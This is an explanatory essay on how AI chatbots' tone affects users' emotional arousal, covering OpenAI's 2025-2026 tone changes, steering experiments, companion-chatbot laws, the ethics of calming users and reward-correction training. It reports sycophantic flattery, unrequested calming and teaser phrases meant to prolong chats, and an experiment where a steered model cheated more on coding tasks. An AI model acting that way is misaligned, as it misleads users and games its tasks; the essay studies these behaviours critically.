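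The replies changed as well. When a user called the model the wisest AI they had ever met, the pretrained version thanked them for their kind words before admitting its limitations. The finished assistant said that "receiving praise like that actually makes me a bit uncomfortable". The second reply is less excitable and less sycophantic, but it isn't calm in Russell's sense, because calm is pleasant on his circle. "Gloomy" and "brooding" belong in the lower left of the circle, with the sad reply about the resignation email.

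This is limited evidence about preference training. The researchers compared the model before and after all of its later training, so they can't tell whether human comparisons, written principles or something else caused the shift. They also measured internal activity, which may not show in the model's wording. In another of their experiments, strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on coding tasks without any visible sign of emotion in its writing.

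They also steered the model with the emotion vectors to test the effect on sycophancy. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one test message, a user was frightened because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. The unmodified model politely explained coincidence and suggested a test. With "loving" added, it spoke of the user's "gift" and encouraged them to paint with intention. With "calm" subtracted, it swore, told the user they were having a breakdown and ordered them in capitals to see a psychiatrist at once.

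The three vectors that increased sycophancy all represent pleasant states, so valence explains the result better than arousal does. A developer who steers a model towards calm may also make it more sycophantic, while steering it away from calm may make its replies alarmed, which would be especially unhelpful to a frightened user.

### The same votes can train different assistants

Developers choose how to use human preferences. Prolific found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, with a correlation of about 0.01 between a model's order of arrival and its sycophancy. One company's flagship went from among the most sycophantic models in the comparison to roughly neutral in a single generation. Voters still liked flattery, so the company must have rewarded something else more or penalised flattery directly.

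Arousal probably works the same way. An assistant will tend to become livelier if its developer rewards momentary approval and people approve of lively replies. It can become calmer if other rewards count for more, just as OpenAI's main reward signal limited sycophancy until the April update weakened that signal's influence. Anthropic's result shows that a commercial assistant can come out of training with weaker signs of arousal, whatever part human preferences played.

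Before training starts, a developer could check whether its rewards favor arousing or calm replies by sampling a hundred or so replies to each of many messages, scoring each reply for arousal and reward, and seeing whether the two scores rise together. Public rankings can't reveal this because they only compare models with one another. If every company rewarded arousal slightly, all the assistants' replies could become more arousing while their rankings stayed the same.

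## What happened when AI companies changed their chatbots' tone?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone repeatedly after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Users first complained that the chatbot was cold, and later that it tried to soothe them when they were not upset. The changes were not experiments, and although OpenAI published short descriptions of them and some test results, it published no measurements of how emotionally aroused users felt.

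The table lists the changes that matter most for arousal, with dates from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI changed | What the change mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 less reserved | Warmth |
| 3 October 2025 | Trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and de-escalate | Response to distress |
| 19 December 2025 | Added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji | Warmth and pleasant arousal |
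| 10 February 2026 | Made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" | Probably expressed arousal |
| 3 March 2026 | Cut lines such as "Stop. Take a breath." | Explicit calming |
| 16 March 2026 | Reduced teaser phrases at the end of replies | Curiosity |
| 5 May 2026 | Cut unnecessary follow-up questions and emoji | Curiosity and pleasant arousal |

### Too cold, then warmer

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, with a manner that OpenAI called "clear, neutral, and adaptable". Users could instead choose one of four other personalities, including Listener, which was meant to be warm and laid-back and to reflect people's thoughts back with "calm clarity". In November OpenAI renamed Listener "Friendly", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*.

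Many people wanted GPT-4o back after OpenAI launched GPT-5. OpenAI restored it for paying users five days after the launch. Three days later, it made GPT-5 warmer because users had found the new model "too reserved and professional". The change added small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests.

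In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's then head of model behaviour wrote that more and more people felt they were talking to "someone" when they used ChatGPT. That helps explain why a change in its tone upset them. We can't tell from this whether they missed GPT-4o's friendliness or its energy, since a warm reply can be as calm as a reserved one.

OpenAI continued in the same direction in November with GPT-5.1, which it said would be "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), a spokesperson said that warmth and sycophancy come from different model behaviours, which OpenAI can train and test independently. The company had been less confident in August, when it called warmth without sycophancy an ongoing research challenge. Oxford researchers who trained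 models to be warmer found that the models also made more errors, so warmth and sycophancy can be separated only with some effort, if at all. If OpenAI can separate warmth from sycophancy, it could plausibly do the same for arousal.

GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. Engadget described it as a "professional makeover" and reported that some users were already complaining about its tone. Eight days later OpenAI added the separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

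Such settings let people who enjoy a lively assistant keep one, but they are a crude way to control arousal. Since November 2025, a change to ChatGPT's personality settings has applied to every chat, including existing ones. Someone who turns up the enthusiasm while planning a holiday may still have it turned up a month later, when they write about a row with their sister.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. Users who had gone back to it could no longer do so. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people expected to mourn a changed companion somewhat less if they could return to the old version.

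### "Stop. Take a breath."

By early 2026 users had a different complaint: GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that gives quick answers, assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that it told people to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling", and opened replies with "First of all — you're not broken". Reddit users said they felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions.

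OpenAI largely accepted the criticism. When it announced its next model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it said the old tone could feel overbearing or convey "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and that the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

The announcement includes both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 began by telling the user that they were not broken and that it wasn't just them. It then listed reasons, such as demanding careers and people who expect to move away, and added that none of this made the user unlovable. The user had not said they felt broken or unlovable. Someone who was only curious or mildly fed up might wonder why the answer implied that they did.

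GPT-5.3's reply opened by saying that dating in the city is hard for many people, even clever and good-looking ones, and that they are usually not to blame. OpenAI says this reply "jumps straight into the answer", which is only partly true because it still includes reassurance. The reassurance is now about people in general, so the user can decide whether it applies to them.

The new reply suggests that dating there is especially frustrating for "high-quality people" who are thoughtful and emotionally deep, then attributes similar qualities to the user. That is closer to flattery than anything in the old reply. OpenAI removed an unwanted attempt at comfort, but its example doesn't show that the model had become better at judging what the user felt or needed.

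The pair of replies illustrates reassurance that the user didn't ask for. Neither reply tells the user to calm down, whereas the lines that users mocked most were instructions. The reassurance and the instructions are both explicit attempts to manage the user's feelings, and they probably failed for overlapping reasons.

### Two separate mistakes

The first mistake was misreading the user's state. Even a fairly accurate model will often mistake other users for agitated ones if most of its users are not agitated. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages come from agitated users, and the model judges both agitated and non-agitated users correctly 90% of the time. It would correctly flag 45 of those 50 messages, but it would also wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. If it responded to all 140 flagged messages by trying to calm the user, about two-thirds of those attempts would be unnecessary.

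These numbers are invented, and real models may do worse. In the PAIR study, Claude Opus 4.8 did little better than chance at telling whether people's arousal was low or high, even though they had described an emotional event at some length. A one-line question about dating gives a model far less to go on.

The second mistake was to give an order. People in Cox and colleagues' experiment got angrier at a chatbot that told them what to do than at one that made suggestions, and "Stop" is a very blunt order. Opening a reply this way would be a poor choice even for a user who really was agitated. Clinicians who work with agitated patients are supposed to find out what the person wants and help with it where they can, and starting with breathing instructions delays that help.

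The two mistakes need different fixes. Better detection of agitation would spare calm users an unnecessary line, but agitated users would still get the same command. Softer wording ("If this is getting to you, we can go through it slowly") would be less bossy, but it might still puzzle a calm user who had asked how to descale a kettle.

The episode is a weak field test of explicit calming. Entrepreneur reported that the lines did the opposite of calming people, but its evidence was complaints, and people the lines had helped had little reason to say so on Reddit. OpenAI did not publish how often the lines appeared or how users reacted to them in private. The March update also reduced refusals, moralising preambles and factual errors, so any later rise in satisfaction couldn't be credited to the missing lines alone. It is fair to conclude that routine, unprompted calming annoys enough people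 to be a commercial problem, but it is unknown whether it raised anyone's felt arousal, or by how much.

The episode also didn't test a calm manner without the command "Take a breath." For the dating question, such a reply might begin: "Many people in San Francisco expect to move within a year or two, which makes them slow to commit. A weekly class or club helps, because you see the same people more than once." This reply expresses little arousal and makes no claim about the user's feelings. Disliking the command doesn't give anyone a reason to dislike this reply. OpenAI's February update, meant to make GPT-5.2 more measured and grounded, may have moved replies in this direction, but the company reported no results for it and replaced the model three weeks later.

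### Fewer teasers

Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to use fewer teaser phrases, such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Much like "I want to say one more thing", the most effective goodbye tactic in the companion experiments, these phrases hold back information so that the user has a reason to reply.

The San Francisco answer that OpenAI had just presented as an improvement had such an ending, offering "a sharper take" and a "real question" if the user wanted one. So OpenAI was still removing the habit from a model it had recently tuned for a more natural style. OpenAI didn't explain in the release notes how the model acquired the habit. It could have come from training on people's preferences or from imitating clickbait.

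The change is some evidence that a developer will give up phrases that probably prolong conversations. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep them, because it had begun testing adverts for some users on free and low-cost plans in February, and longer conversations have more room for adverts. But OpenAI did not report whether conversations got shorter, and users who found the teasers irritating may have been leaving anyway.

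Later updates mostly continued the cutbacks. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant, the default from May 2026, as more direct, and said a June update made its formatting more restrained. When GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October, OpenAI described its visuals, interactive tools and ability to begin answering before it has finished thinking, but didn't mention tone.

### What OpenAI's rules and tests cover

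OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says it can be adapted. Both a frantic reply and a quiet one could have all three qualities.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October added guidance on well-being. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, said that under a new section on real-world ties, models should avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Models should also acknowledge the feelings of someone who may be delusional or manic without reinforcing baseless beliefs. This guidance separates sympathy from agreement, which matters in the spirals described earlier, but it does not specify how animated the sympathy should be.

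Two other OpenAI commitments are indirectly relevant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or time on its site that does them no good. That would rule out stirring people up merely to keep them talking, but not a lively style that users like. OpenAI published its principles for under-18s, in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, in December 2025, the same month it released the model that left adults feeling infantilised. The principles include a promise not to be condescending to teenagers.

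OpenAI's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab measured outcomes in users, whereas its October 2025 work on distress graded ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress, responds to it and guides people towards help. It also reports that replies falling short of the company's desired behaviour dropped by 65% to 80%. This reduction is relative, so if 100 of 1,000 test replies had been unsatisfactory before the update, 20 to 35 would be afterwards.

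The percentage is the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard, and it doesn't measure users' arousal. A reply can acknowledge someone's fear, avoid endorsing a delusion and give the number of a crisis line, and the person reading it may still become more frightened. For someone in danger, the standard is probably the right thing to check first, since a reply that calmed them but left out the crisis line would be worse than one that included it but frightened them.

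Tests of this kind can also encourage false alarms. If every test conversation involves a person in distress, a model can do well by treating everyone as distressed. In October, OpenAI trained its default model to detect distress more reliably. By March, it was acknowledging complaints that a successor, GPT-5.2, treated users as distressed when they weren't. The October training may have contributed, but OpenAI's March announcement didn't give a cause, and GPT-5.2 differed from the October model in many other ways. Tests could guard against this problem by including plenty of ordinary questions and counting unneeded comfort as an error.

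OpenAI also said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. A test for reliance could detect a harm of calming that a test for arousal would miss, because someone whom ChatGPT soothes every night may be calmer but also less likely to call a friend.

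None of OpenAI's release notes from June 2025 to October 2026 mentions emotional arousal or reports a test for it. The closest terms they use for tone are "enthusiastic", "measured" and "grounded", which they don't define. OpenAI does have rules or tests for related qualities and risks, including warmth, sycophancy, reliance and acute distress. These don't cover ordinary conversations in which an assistant makes an annoyed person angrier without flattering them, deluding them or making them dependent.

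A written rule about arousal would at least be testable. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a method for checking whether models follow their developers' published rules, in which one model writes prompts to probe a rule and another judges the replies. It covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 rules, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. One rule was to be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 broke it by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it by giving more balanced encouragement. A rule such as "Don't sound more alarmed than the facts warrant" is no vaguer. However, the method would check only the reply, and its judges would make the same errors that language models make when they rate arousal.

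### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, mainly guards against the worst outcomes. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison of Chinese and American approaches, argues that the laws in California and New York let people decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm. Just Security likewise describes US state law as centred on suicide prevention and the protection of children. It favours a federal rule that would treat emotional dependency as a risk at any age. On either description, a companion chatbot that kept an adult angry about their ex-husband for three hours would fall outside the main concern of California's law, unless the conversation turned to self-harm.

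China's rules cover more of ordinary emotional life. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction with the public. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the authorities were concerned about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures also make providers liable if they fail to comply.

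One provision comes close to addressing the arousal users feel. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), these services may not generate content for minors that could "trigger extreme emotional responses" and so harm their physical or mental well-being. The provision covers the effect on the user as well as what the chatbot expresses, while OpenAI's published descriptions of tone do not address that effect.

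The term "extreme" presumably covers a teenager's silent despair, which involves little arousal, as well as rage or panic. Most everyday agitation would not meet the provision's threshold. To comply, a provider would have to decide how to recognise an extreme response from text, and the evidence from PAIR suggests that asking a language model to estimate it would not be enough. The provision does not protect adults.

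## Should an assistant try to calm its users?

A developer that wanted to control how its assistant affects people's arousal would have to decide what to aim for. Four policies cover most of the possibilities:

- Lower it by default. The assistant writes more quietly than the user and tries to leave them calmer.
- Never raise it. The assistant can be as lively as the user, but no livelier.
- Match it. The assistant copies the user's level, whatever that is.
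- Let the user choose. People pick a style in the settings and the assistant keeps to it.

Three users show how these differ. A tenant has had no heating for five weeks, and the landlord has ignored every message and just put up the rent. A jobseeker writes "I GOT THE JOB!!!" A third user has not slept for three days and believes their theory of gravity will end war.

| Policy | Furious tenant | Jobseeker | Sleepless theorist |
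|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it by default | Explains quietly how to demand repairs, but may make the wrong sound minor | "Congratulations. Check the notice period before you sign." | Suggests leaving the theory until they have slept |
| Never raise it | Can be quiet, or as angry as the tenant | Can celebrate with them | Can be as excited as they are |
| Match it | Joins in the fury | Celebrates with them | Treats the theory as thrilling |
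| Let the user choose | Uses a style the tenant picked before the dispute | Suits them if they picked a lively style | Lets them pick the most exciting style available |

None of the policies works for all three. Lowering arousal suits the theorist, who may be manic, but is worst for the jobseeker. Matching has the opposite problem. Even for the theorist, a quiet tone isn't enough. The assistant should also decline to endorse the theory and say that three nights without sleep is a reason to call a doctor today.

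### The case for calming

A calmer person keeps more options open. An angry tenant could stop paying rent, which in many places gives a landlord grounds for eviction, or post the landlord's home address online. The tenant can still do either after waiting a day, but can't undo them once done. This argument holds even if calm people aren't wiser in general, which matters because the evidence that arousal causes rash choices is mixed. It does assume that the assistant's style affects what people do. Relaxation and similar activities reduce anger on average, but nobody has shown that calm writing does.

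A calm default could also protect people at risk whom a developer can't identify in advance, because it applies to every user. OpenAI estimates that only 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Because these signs are so rare, even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who don't have them.

Even small effects matter when an assistant has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that, in a given week, one in 1,000 of 800 million users is about to do something harmful in anger, and calmer wording stops one in 100 of them. That would be 8,000 people a week. But the same default also reaches people with good news. If one in 200 users has some to share, and a tenth of those find the calm reply deflating, it would disappoint 400,000 people. These rates are invented, but they show why a developer can't count only the harm that calmer wording prevents.

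### Paternalism and consent

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. The tenant asked for help with a boiler and didn't ask to be calmed down. People who told ChatGPT they wanted information felt "infantilized" when it tried to soothe them.

Paternalism is easier to defend when a person can't judge their situation clearly. That may be true of the theorist after three days without sleep, but not of the jobseeker. Anger alone doesn't make it true of the tenant, who probably knows more about the flat and the landlord than the assistant does.

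A separate objection concerns consent. Users can ignore an instruction to take a breath, but a quiet style, though less irritating, is harder to refuse because it may change their mood without their noticing.

An exciting style is open to the same objection, because if lively wording excites people, it also does so without their consent. Every reply expresses some level of arousal, so a developer can't avoid the issue by leaving its assistant as lively as training happened to make it. Whether the developer intended to excite users affects how much we blame it, but the users are just as excited either way.

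This comparison shows that calm wording is no more suspect than exciting wording, but it doesn't justify misleading people to keep them calm. One test is whether the assistant could openly explain why it chose its words. Few people would be offended by "I've kept this short because you have a lot to deal with", but almost anyone would be by "I made your landlord's behaviour sound less serious so that you'd be less angry". The test also rules out teasers, since "I held back one point so that you'd reply" is no easier to admit.

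### Anger that fits

Calming the tenant could also take away anger worth having. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) challenges the common advice that victims of injustice shouldn't get angry because anger only makes things worse. Even if the advice is right about the consequences, it doesn't address whether the anger is apt, meaning a fitting response to what happened. Srinivasan compares the advice to an unfaithful lover's saying, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more".

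On Srinivasan's account, anger is apt only if someone has committed a real moral wrong and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. A tenant who is furious about five weeks without heating could easily meet these conditions. A tenant who is furious with every landlord they meet, or who stays furious for life over a late repair, does not. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, argues that a person's reason for being angry need not match the fact that justifies the anger, so more cases of anger would count as apt.

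Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knows the world is unjust and acts well, but feels nothing about the injustice, is missing something. People who express anger also mark a wrong publicly and call on others to recognise it. Victims often have to choose between feeling this anger and improving their situation, a forced choice that Srinivasan calls "affective injustice".

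Srinivasan accepts that giving up anger may sometimes be a sacrifice worth making. She also finds the advice to "nurse your anger!" troubling, because it can treat the sufferer as a tool for a cause. But she demands that critics explain why prudence should outweigh aptness, instead of assuming that it does.

The objection is more serious for an assistant than for a friend. If an assistant calms a million tenants by default, fewer may complain to the authorities or organise with their neighbours, which would benefit landlords who neglect their boilers. The writer Audre Lorde, whom Srinivasan quotes, called anger "a powerful source of energy serving progress and change". Nobody has measured whether calm chatbot replies make people less likely to complain. A developer would also have a conflict of interest whenever its assistant calmed people who were angry with the developer.

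Other philosophers are more suspicious of anger. Martha Nussbaum argues that it generally involves a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. Srinivasan replies that angry people often want the wrongdoer to recognise what they did, which is not the same as revenge. Glen Pettigrove objects that anger distorts judgement. In a passage Srinivasan quotes, he writes that, according to psychological studies, someone angry about work is more likely to kick the cat and more likely to think the cat deserves it.

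Pettigrove's point matters because aptness depends on the facts, and the assistant has heard only one side. The landlord may have spent five weeks waiting for a part. Srinivasan would say that a tenant who reasonably but wrongly believed the landlord was neglecting them had an excuse for being angry, but that the anger wasn't apt. Srinivasan thinks it is largely an open empirical question whether anger does more to reveal the truth or to obscure it.

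The best reply to Srinivasan is that anger can be fitting, but a calm style doesn't have to oppose it. An assistant could fully recognise the wrong in quiet language: "Five weeks without heating is wrong, and you have good reason to be angry. Here is a letter that asks for a repair date and lists the messages he ignored."

It may even reduce the conflict that worries Srinivasan, who suggests making anger less damaging to the people who feel it. Srinivasan also doubts that people can feel anger without showing it, since for many a raised voice is part of being angry. A measured letter could therefore be harder for the tenant to write than it seems. If the assistant drafts the letter, the tenant can stay furious and still send something that might get the boiler fixed.

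This reply justifies calm wording, but not a policy of making users feel calmer. If the tenant is just as angry after reading the letter, a developer who accepts Srinivasan's argument has no reason to count that as a failure.

### How people want to feel

People also differ in how aroused they want to be. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai's affect valuation theory distinguishes how people feel (actual affect) from how they want to feel (ideal affect). It predicts that culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction by combining 124 datasets on more than 31,000 people.

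The table shows how much some of these groups wanted to experience excited states, such as enthusiasm, and calm ones, such as peacefulness. Zero is a person's average rating across all the feelings on the questionnaire, and the units are standard deviations of that person's own ratings. This corrects for people who habitually give high or extreme answers.

| Group | Excited states | Calm states |
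|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| East Asian Americans | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| East Asians | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| Taiwanese | 0.59 | 1.02 |
| South Koreans | 0.64 | 0.80 |

European Americans valued excitement more than East Asians did, by 0.32 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time, so a user's background is a weak predictor of what that user wants. The gap between Japanese and South Koreans was much larger, at 0.85 standard deviations, and a single setting for all East Asian users would not account for that difference.

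In Tsai's original studies, published in 2006, European Americans valued calm less than the East Asian groups did. In the combined data, European Americans valued it slightly more than East Asians, by 0.15 standard deviations, and their ratings of it rose over the two decades. Every group in the table valued calm more than excitement.

*The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life*, by Crabtree and Lai, reports a similar preference in a 2020 survey of 116 countries and territories, where 72% of adults said they would rather live a calm life and 16% an exciting one. The share who chose calm was 85% in East Asia, 75% in the United States and Canada, 68% in Western Europe and 56% in South Asia, where another 24% wanted both. People in Georgia preferred an exciting life, and people in Vietnam had no clear preference.

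These regional averages give populous countries more weight. The countries that ranked highest for preferring calm were mostly in Africa, according to the World Happiness Foundation's *Insights from the first global survey of balance and harmony*. The pandemic may also have made a calm life more attractive that year.

If a developer had to choose one level of arousal for everyone, these figures would favour calm. But they also show that a single level is a poor idea, because groups differ and because people want more of both calm and excitement than they have. On a five-point scale, the people in Tsai and colleagues' data rated their actual calm at 3.06 and their ideal at 3.95. For excitement, the figures were 2.76 and 3.54. An assistant that only lowered arousal would help people feel calmer but wouldn't give them the excitement they also want.

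The same data are a problem for matching. Actual and ideal excitement correlated at only 0.44, and actual and ideal calm at 0.28. Even an assistant that read a user's state perfectly could infer little from it about the state the user wanted to be in.

None of these people were rating a chatbot, and someone who wants a calm life may still want an excited reply to news of a job offer. What people say they value also may not predict how they respond to someone's manner. Tsai and colleagues describe economic games in which East Asians entrusted more money to calm partners than to excited ones. European Americans trusted both about equally, although they too said they valued calm more.

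### Sharing good news

The jobseeker's case depends more on the occasion than on culture. In a diary study reported in *What Do You Do When Things Go Right?* (Gable, Reis and colleagues, 2004), 154 students told someone about their best event of the day on about 71% of days. On those days they scored higher on a scale of activated positive feelings, even after the researchers controlled for how important the event was. The scale combines pleasantness with arousal, so it can't show which of the two went up.

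Members of 59 dating couples also reported how their partners usually reacted to good news. People with enthusiastic partners were more satisfied with the relationship, with correlations of 0.29 for women and 0.33 for men. People whose partners were "silently supportive" or similarly quiet were less satisfied (−0.34 for women and −0.29 for men). These correlations don't show that enthusiasm causes satisfaction, since people in happy relationships may describe their partners more generously.

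*Are You Happy for Me?* (Reis, Smith and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a stranger's enthusiasm makes people value a happy event more. In the experiment, 83 students described a happy event to an interviewer who was either enthusiastic or bored. Both groups valued the event more highly afterwards, but ratings rose by 0.91 with the enthusiastic interviewer and 0.36 with the bored one, on a scale drawn as a 17-centimetre line. Ratings of another event, which the students had not discussed, rose more in the bored group, so the result is less clear than it looks.

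The bored interviewers yawned, slouched and avoided eye contact, so the experiment compared enthusiasm with indifference, not with quiet, warm interest. Gable and colleagues' measure of enthusiasm has a similar problem, since a partner also scores higher for asking questions and showing concern. The jobseeker might be just as pleased with a quieter reply such as "You got it, after all those interviews. What did they say when they rang?", but nobody has tested that.

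Still, the research is a good reason not to answer all good news with the reply in the first row of the policy table. A default that suits a furious tenant can be wrong for the same person a week later, when the boiler works and they have a new job. This is a stronger argument against one global default than the cultural averages are, because it applies even to a single user.

### Does "never raise it" escape the objections?

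A rule against raising users' arousal is much less paternalistic than a rule to lower it. The assistant doesn't have to calm the angry tenant, and it can celebrate with the jobseeker. But it can also match the excitement of the theorist, who needs protection most.

A rule against raising users' arousal also depends on what counts as raising it. Strong feelings usually fade, so a reply that keeps someone at their current level for an hour may leave them more worked up than no reply would have. A stricter rule would forbid replies that leave people more aroused than they would otherwise have been, but a developer could test compliance only with a comparison group.

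Sometimes an assistant should raise arousal. If the tenant calmly mentions that the boiler is running again but everyone in the flat has a headache, the cause may be carbon monoxide, and they need to get out now. An exception for emergencies would cover that case, but not a tenant who has resigned themselves to five cold weeks and might, on Srinivasan's view, have good reason to be angrier. It might not cover good news, either. In Gable and colleagues' questionnaire, one sign of an enthusiastic partner is that the partner sometimes seems "even more happy and excited than I am".

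People with little energy are the hardest case for the rule. Someone who has been in bed all day and writes "can't be bothered with anything" gains nothing from an equally listless reply. A brisker one might help: "Open the curtains, then tell me what's in the fridge." Behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, is based on the related idea that doing things can lift a person's mood even when they don't feel like it. People who began a PAIR session dejected reported more arousal afterwards, though PAIR may not have been the cause.

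Thayer's distinction between energy and tension suggests a better rule, that an assistant shouldn't make people more tense without good reason. The assistant could then energise someone who is listless and share the jobseeker's delight. But this rule doesn't help the theorist, who may be full of energy and not tense at all. No rule based on a single scale works for all these users, and the theorist probably needs a separate rule about lost sleep and grandiose beliefs.

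Letting users choose the assistant's style addresses many of the objections about consent and culture, but the developer still sets the style for everyone who never opens the settings. Users' choices may also be least reliable when they matter most. Letting them decide in advance would partly solve this problem. For example, someone with bipolar disorder could ask, while well, for a quiet style whenever they have been writing through the night, even though they might resent that instruction at the time.

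### Disagreements about facts and values

Suppose a large trial found that calm wording halved the number of threats people sent in anger, had no effect on complaints to the authorities, and made sharing good news slightly less enjoyable. That would settle several factual disputes by showing that style changes behaviour, that calm wording doesn't discourage people with a reason to complain, and roughly how dull users find it. How accurately an assistant can detect agitation and whether a brisk reply helps someone who is depressed are also factual questions.

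The trial would not show whether fitting anger is worth having when it changes nothing. Srinivasan and the critics of anger could accept all its results and still disagree about that. It also would not show whether a company may try to change people's feelings without asking them, or how many deflated jobseekers would be acceptable to prevent one threat.

Some disagreements involve both factual and moral questions. It is a medical question whether the theorist can still make sound decisions, but a moral one how far an assistant should go against their wishes if they can't. Similarly, surveys can show that users in Japan want less excitement on average than users in South Korea, but it takes a moral judgment to decide whether it is fair to give someone a quieter assistant because of where they live.

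## Can a model be trained to write more calmly?

A developer can try to make a model write more calmly by correcting the reward used in training, training the model towards a chosen level of arousal, giving it a calm character, or adjusting its internal activity while it writes. The experiments that scored arousal lowered it only slightly, and none of them asked people whether the replies seemed calmer.

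### Correcting the reward

If raters favour lively replies, a developer can estimate how strongly they do so and subtract that amount from the reward:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − w × a(y)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to message x, and a(y) is the reply's arousal score. The style weight w is the extra reward a reply gets for being one unit more arousing than an otherwise equally good reply. Li and colleagues estimated weights of this kind to adjust Chatbot Arena's rankings, and a developer could estimate one from its own comparisons of replies.

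Suppose the lively reply about the resignation email has a reward of 2.0 and an arousal score of 0.6, while the calm one has a reward of 1.8 and an arousal score of −0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the lively reply about 55% of the time. If w is 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 1.7 and 2.0, so training now favours the calm reply.

The adjustment can be too strong or too weak. If lively replies also tend to be more helpful and the developer doesn't account for that, w will be too large and good answers will lose reward. Errors in the arousal scores make w too small. If half the variation in the scores is noise, the estimated weight will be about half the true one, and about half of the raters' preference will remain. Because the same weight applies to every message, an urgent warning about carbon monoxide also loses as much reward as an equally urgent reply about an email.

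Another way to correct a reward model is to retrain it on counterfactual pairs, two versions of a reply that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, but they did not test arousal.

They first measured the problem. A language model rewrote each reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that both versions would have the side effects of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward model favoured features that people slightly disliked.

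To retrain the reward models, the researchers took pairs of replies in which neither showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. They then trained the models to prefer the chosen reply to this exaggerated one. The models' disagreement with people (miscalibration) fell by 6.9 percentage points. The gap between how often the models favoured the exaggerated version and how often people did (the difference in skew) shrank by 10.6 points. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

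Retraining reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 points for vagueness, but increased it from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had already favoured sycophantic replies less often than people did, and retraining widened that gap. The same could happen with arousal if a developer retrained a reward model without first checking whether it favoured arousing replies more or less often than people do.

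Matching raters' preferences is also the wrong goal if those preferences are the problem. If most raters pick the lively version, a well-calibrated reward model will score it higher. A developer would have to choose the labels itself, perhaps preferring the quiet version for the furious tenant and the lively one for the jobseeker. Where tone shouldn't matter, it could include each pair twice with opposite labels, which would train a Bradley-Terry reward model to score the two versions equally.

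### Training towards a target

Kim and Khalid trained directly on measured valence and arousal. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and a target, such as 0.3 for valence and −0.4 for arousal, on scales from −1 to 1.
2. Sample several replies from the untrained model and score each with the EmoBank regressor.
3. Pair up replies where one is closer to the target than the other by more than 0.2.
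4. Use DPO to train the model to prefer the closer reply in each pair.

In this example, a reply that scores 0.2 for valence and −0.1 for arousal is a straight-line distance of 0.32 from the target, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.54 away. The distances differ by more than 0.2, so the pair goes into the training data. Including valence in the target should discourage the model from becoming gloomy when asked for less arousal.

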